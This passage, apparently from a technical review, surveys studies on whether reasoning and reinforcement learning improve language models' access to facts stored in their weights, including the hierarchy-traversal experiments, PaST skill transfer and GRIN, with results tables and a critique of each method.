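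Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11 points for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. The comparison between stored and missing facts is not entirely fair, since the few facts a strong model fails to store are probably also hard to infer. Still, the evidence that reasoning improves access is strong, because the model's weights are the same with and without reasoning.

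### Finding a fact through a hierarchy

Medical codes are a good test of how reasoning can guide recall because they are arranged in a known hierarchy. Code 57.95 in one catalogue means "Replacement of indwelling urinary catheter". A model can try to recall this directly, or it can first recall the chapter on the urinary system and then the group of codes that begin with 57. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) told instruct models to work through the hierarchy this way before answering.

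On multiple-choice questions about such codes, DeepSeek-V3, an instruct model, scored 54.1% when it answered directly, and the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. With the instructions, they scored 71.7% and 79.2%, so the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5. The instruct model therefore had much of the knowledge it needed but did not use it by default. However, it may not have stored every code, because knowing the right chapter can be enough to rule out some options.

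Developers train instruct and reasoning models differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with PopQA questions that Qwen3 8B had got wrong three times in a row. To estimate which facts the model had seen, they counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared near each other in Dolma, an open collection of training text. They trained the model on 731 questions with a count of zero and tested it on 208 with counts above 100. The two sets asked about different kinds of facts, so the model could not simply learn which answers were common.

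Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, or 21 correct answers, while SFT on the same training questions produced only two. In a model with 30 billion weights, reinforcement learning reached 7.1% and SFT 0.6%. This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning improved access to stored facts, because the tested facts were common and the training questions were about other facts.

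The starting point of 0% exaggerates the gain somewhat. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a 73% chance of getting it wrong three times in a row, so even an unchanged model might get a few of these questions right on another attempt. Dolma also only roughly approximates Qwen's training data. The reward counted any response containing the right answer as correct, which could encourage a model to list several candidates.

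Varying the training method showed that the model needed to keep generating new answers as it learned. It scored 2.4% when it trained repeatedly on correct answers it had generated at the start. It scored 9.6%, practically the same as with GRPO, when it generated new answers for every batch and trained on the correct ones. Yang and colleagues had found a clear advantage for reinforcement learning over rejection tuning and attributed part of it to the penalty for wrong answers. But their rejection-tuned models generated new answers only once per pass through the training questions, which may explain some of that advantage.

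### Training a model to reason about trivia

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning itself. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA questions. An exact answer received a reward of 1, a response that only contained the answer received 0.5, and incorrect formatting reduced the reward by 0.1. The table gives percentage scores by exact match and by a more lenient method, in which another model first extracts the answer from the response.

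| Test | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Extracted answer, before | Extracted answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Exact-match scores rose by about 2.5 to 4.5 times as many percentage points as lenient scores, so most of the apparent improvement came from shorter or better formatted answers. The lenient scores still rose by 9.9 points on TriviaQA and 4.2 on Natural Questions. Fine-tuning on the original model's own correct reasoning raised them by only 3.7 and 0.8 points.

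As Zhang and colleagues point out, this experiment does not show whether the gains come from better access to stored facts or from facts the model was exposed to during this training. The risk of such exposure is greatest for TriviaQA itself, where Yang and colleagues found that about 5% of test questions repeated a fact from a sample of only 10,000 training questions. The smaller gain on Natural Questions is therefore better evidence of improved access.

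The training did not visibly improve the reasoning. Its average length rose only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often stated the right answer earlier instead of working towards it. Ma and Hewitt note that reasoning need not make sense to a human reader to help the model recall a fact, and the success of meaningless filler supports this. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that the training mostly made correct answers more likely and barely changed the reasoning.

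### Adding a recall skill to new documents

All these experiments concern facts from pre-training, which a model may have met many times. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, tested whether reinforcement learning on some documents helps a model to answer questions about others that it has only just learned. Their method, PaST, uses the same kind of weight arithmetic that can add instruction tuning to an updated base model:

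$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + (\theta_{\text{source, RL}} - \theta_{\text{source}})$$

$\theta_{\text{source}}$ is the model's weights after fine-tuning on a set of source documents, and $\theta_{\text{source, RL}}$ is its weights after reinforcement learning on questions about those documents. The difference between the two is the skill that the method transfers. $\theta_{\text{target}}$ is the weights of a model fine-tuned on different documents, and the transferred change includes none of the facts in them.

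The table gives percentage accuracy when the documents are not in the prompt. The SQuAD models trained on passages and on model-generated implications of those passages. LooGLE's documents average more than 21,000 tokens.

| Target documents | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, one passage at a time | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| SQuAD, 200 passages together | 50.6 | 58.7 |
| SQuAD, 2,067 passages together | 43.4 | 49.2 |
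| LooGLE | 30.1 | 38.1 |

PaST also scored nearly as high as reinforcement learning run directly on the target documents. On the first ten LooGLE documents, PaST scored 44.6%, while direct reinforcement learning scored 44.0% after 75 training steps and 46.2% after 100. So most of the benefit of reinforcement learning in this test did not depend on practising with the target facts.

This is good evidence of access to stored facts, but Tang and colleagues did not report what happens when they add the skill to a model that has not seen the target documents, so the interaction effect is unknown. On SQuAD, they started from a base model, so the added skill may include stopping after the answer or making better guesses. The gain also shrank as the number of passages grew. With 200 passages, varied rewrites of the text had brought the same base model to about 91% without reinforcement learning,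 which suggests that the form of the documents was the larger obstacle.

The order of training also mattered. When the researchers took the model that already had the skill and trained it on the target documents, it scored 30.3% on the ten LooGLE documents, below the 32.9% of a model without the skill. Adding the skill to the base model before document training gave 36.5%, and adding it afterwards gave 44.6%. Document training seems to have damaged the skill here, unlike in questions-first training.

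### When training supplies the answer

Reinforcement learning has trouble with a new fact if the model never gives the right answer, because there is no correct attempt to reward. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) solves this by inserting a correct answer among the model's own attempts. Its method, GRIN, first tunes a model on questions and answers generated from the new documents. It then generates a more varied set of questions for this mixed form of reinforcement learning. When the model's own attempts fail, training on the inserted answer directly raises the probability of the right text, as in SFT.

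The researchers built two tests. BLANK's 776 documents cover facts the model has not learned, and include Wikipedia pages newer than its training data. COUNTER's 252 documents contradict what the model has learned, such as by naming a different studio as the maker of a video game. The table gives the percentage of BLANK questions that Qwen3 4B answered correctly. Some questions required one fact, some several, and some a conclusion, such as a person's age when she took a job.

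| Training | One fact | Several facts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Self-Tuning | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| GRIN with SFT as its last stage | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| GRIN with ordinary GRPO as its last stage | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 |

GRIN was no better than Self-Tuning on single facts but much better on questions that required combining them. Part of this advantage may come from the format, since GRIN's reinforcement learning prompts the model to recall relevant facts before answering. On COUNTER, GRIN averaged 43.7% and Self-Tuning 24.6%. With five answers sampled per single-fact question, the model's old answer reappeared for 24% of questions after GRIN and 38% after Self-Tuning.

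After ordinary GRPO, the model was worse than it had been before any training, so the last stage must have done damage. Hou and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of right answers to reward, which therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Because of this damage, the failure is only weak evidence that the new facts were absent from the weights.

GRIN's success does not show that the model had already stored the facts. The training questions came from the same documents as the test questions, so the inserted answers could have taught the model the tested facts. GRIN is therefore a promising way to continue learning from new documents, but PaST is better evidence that a model can gain access to facts it has already stored.
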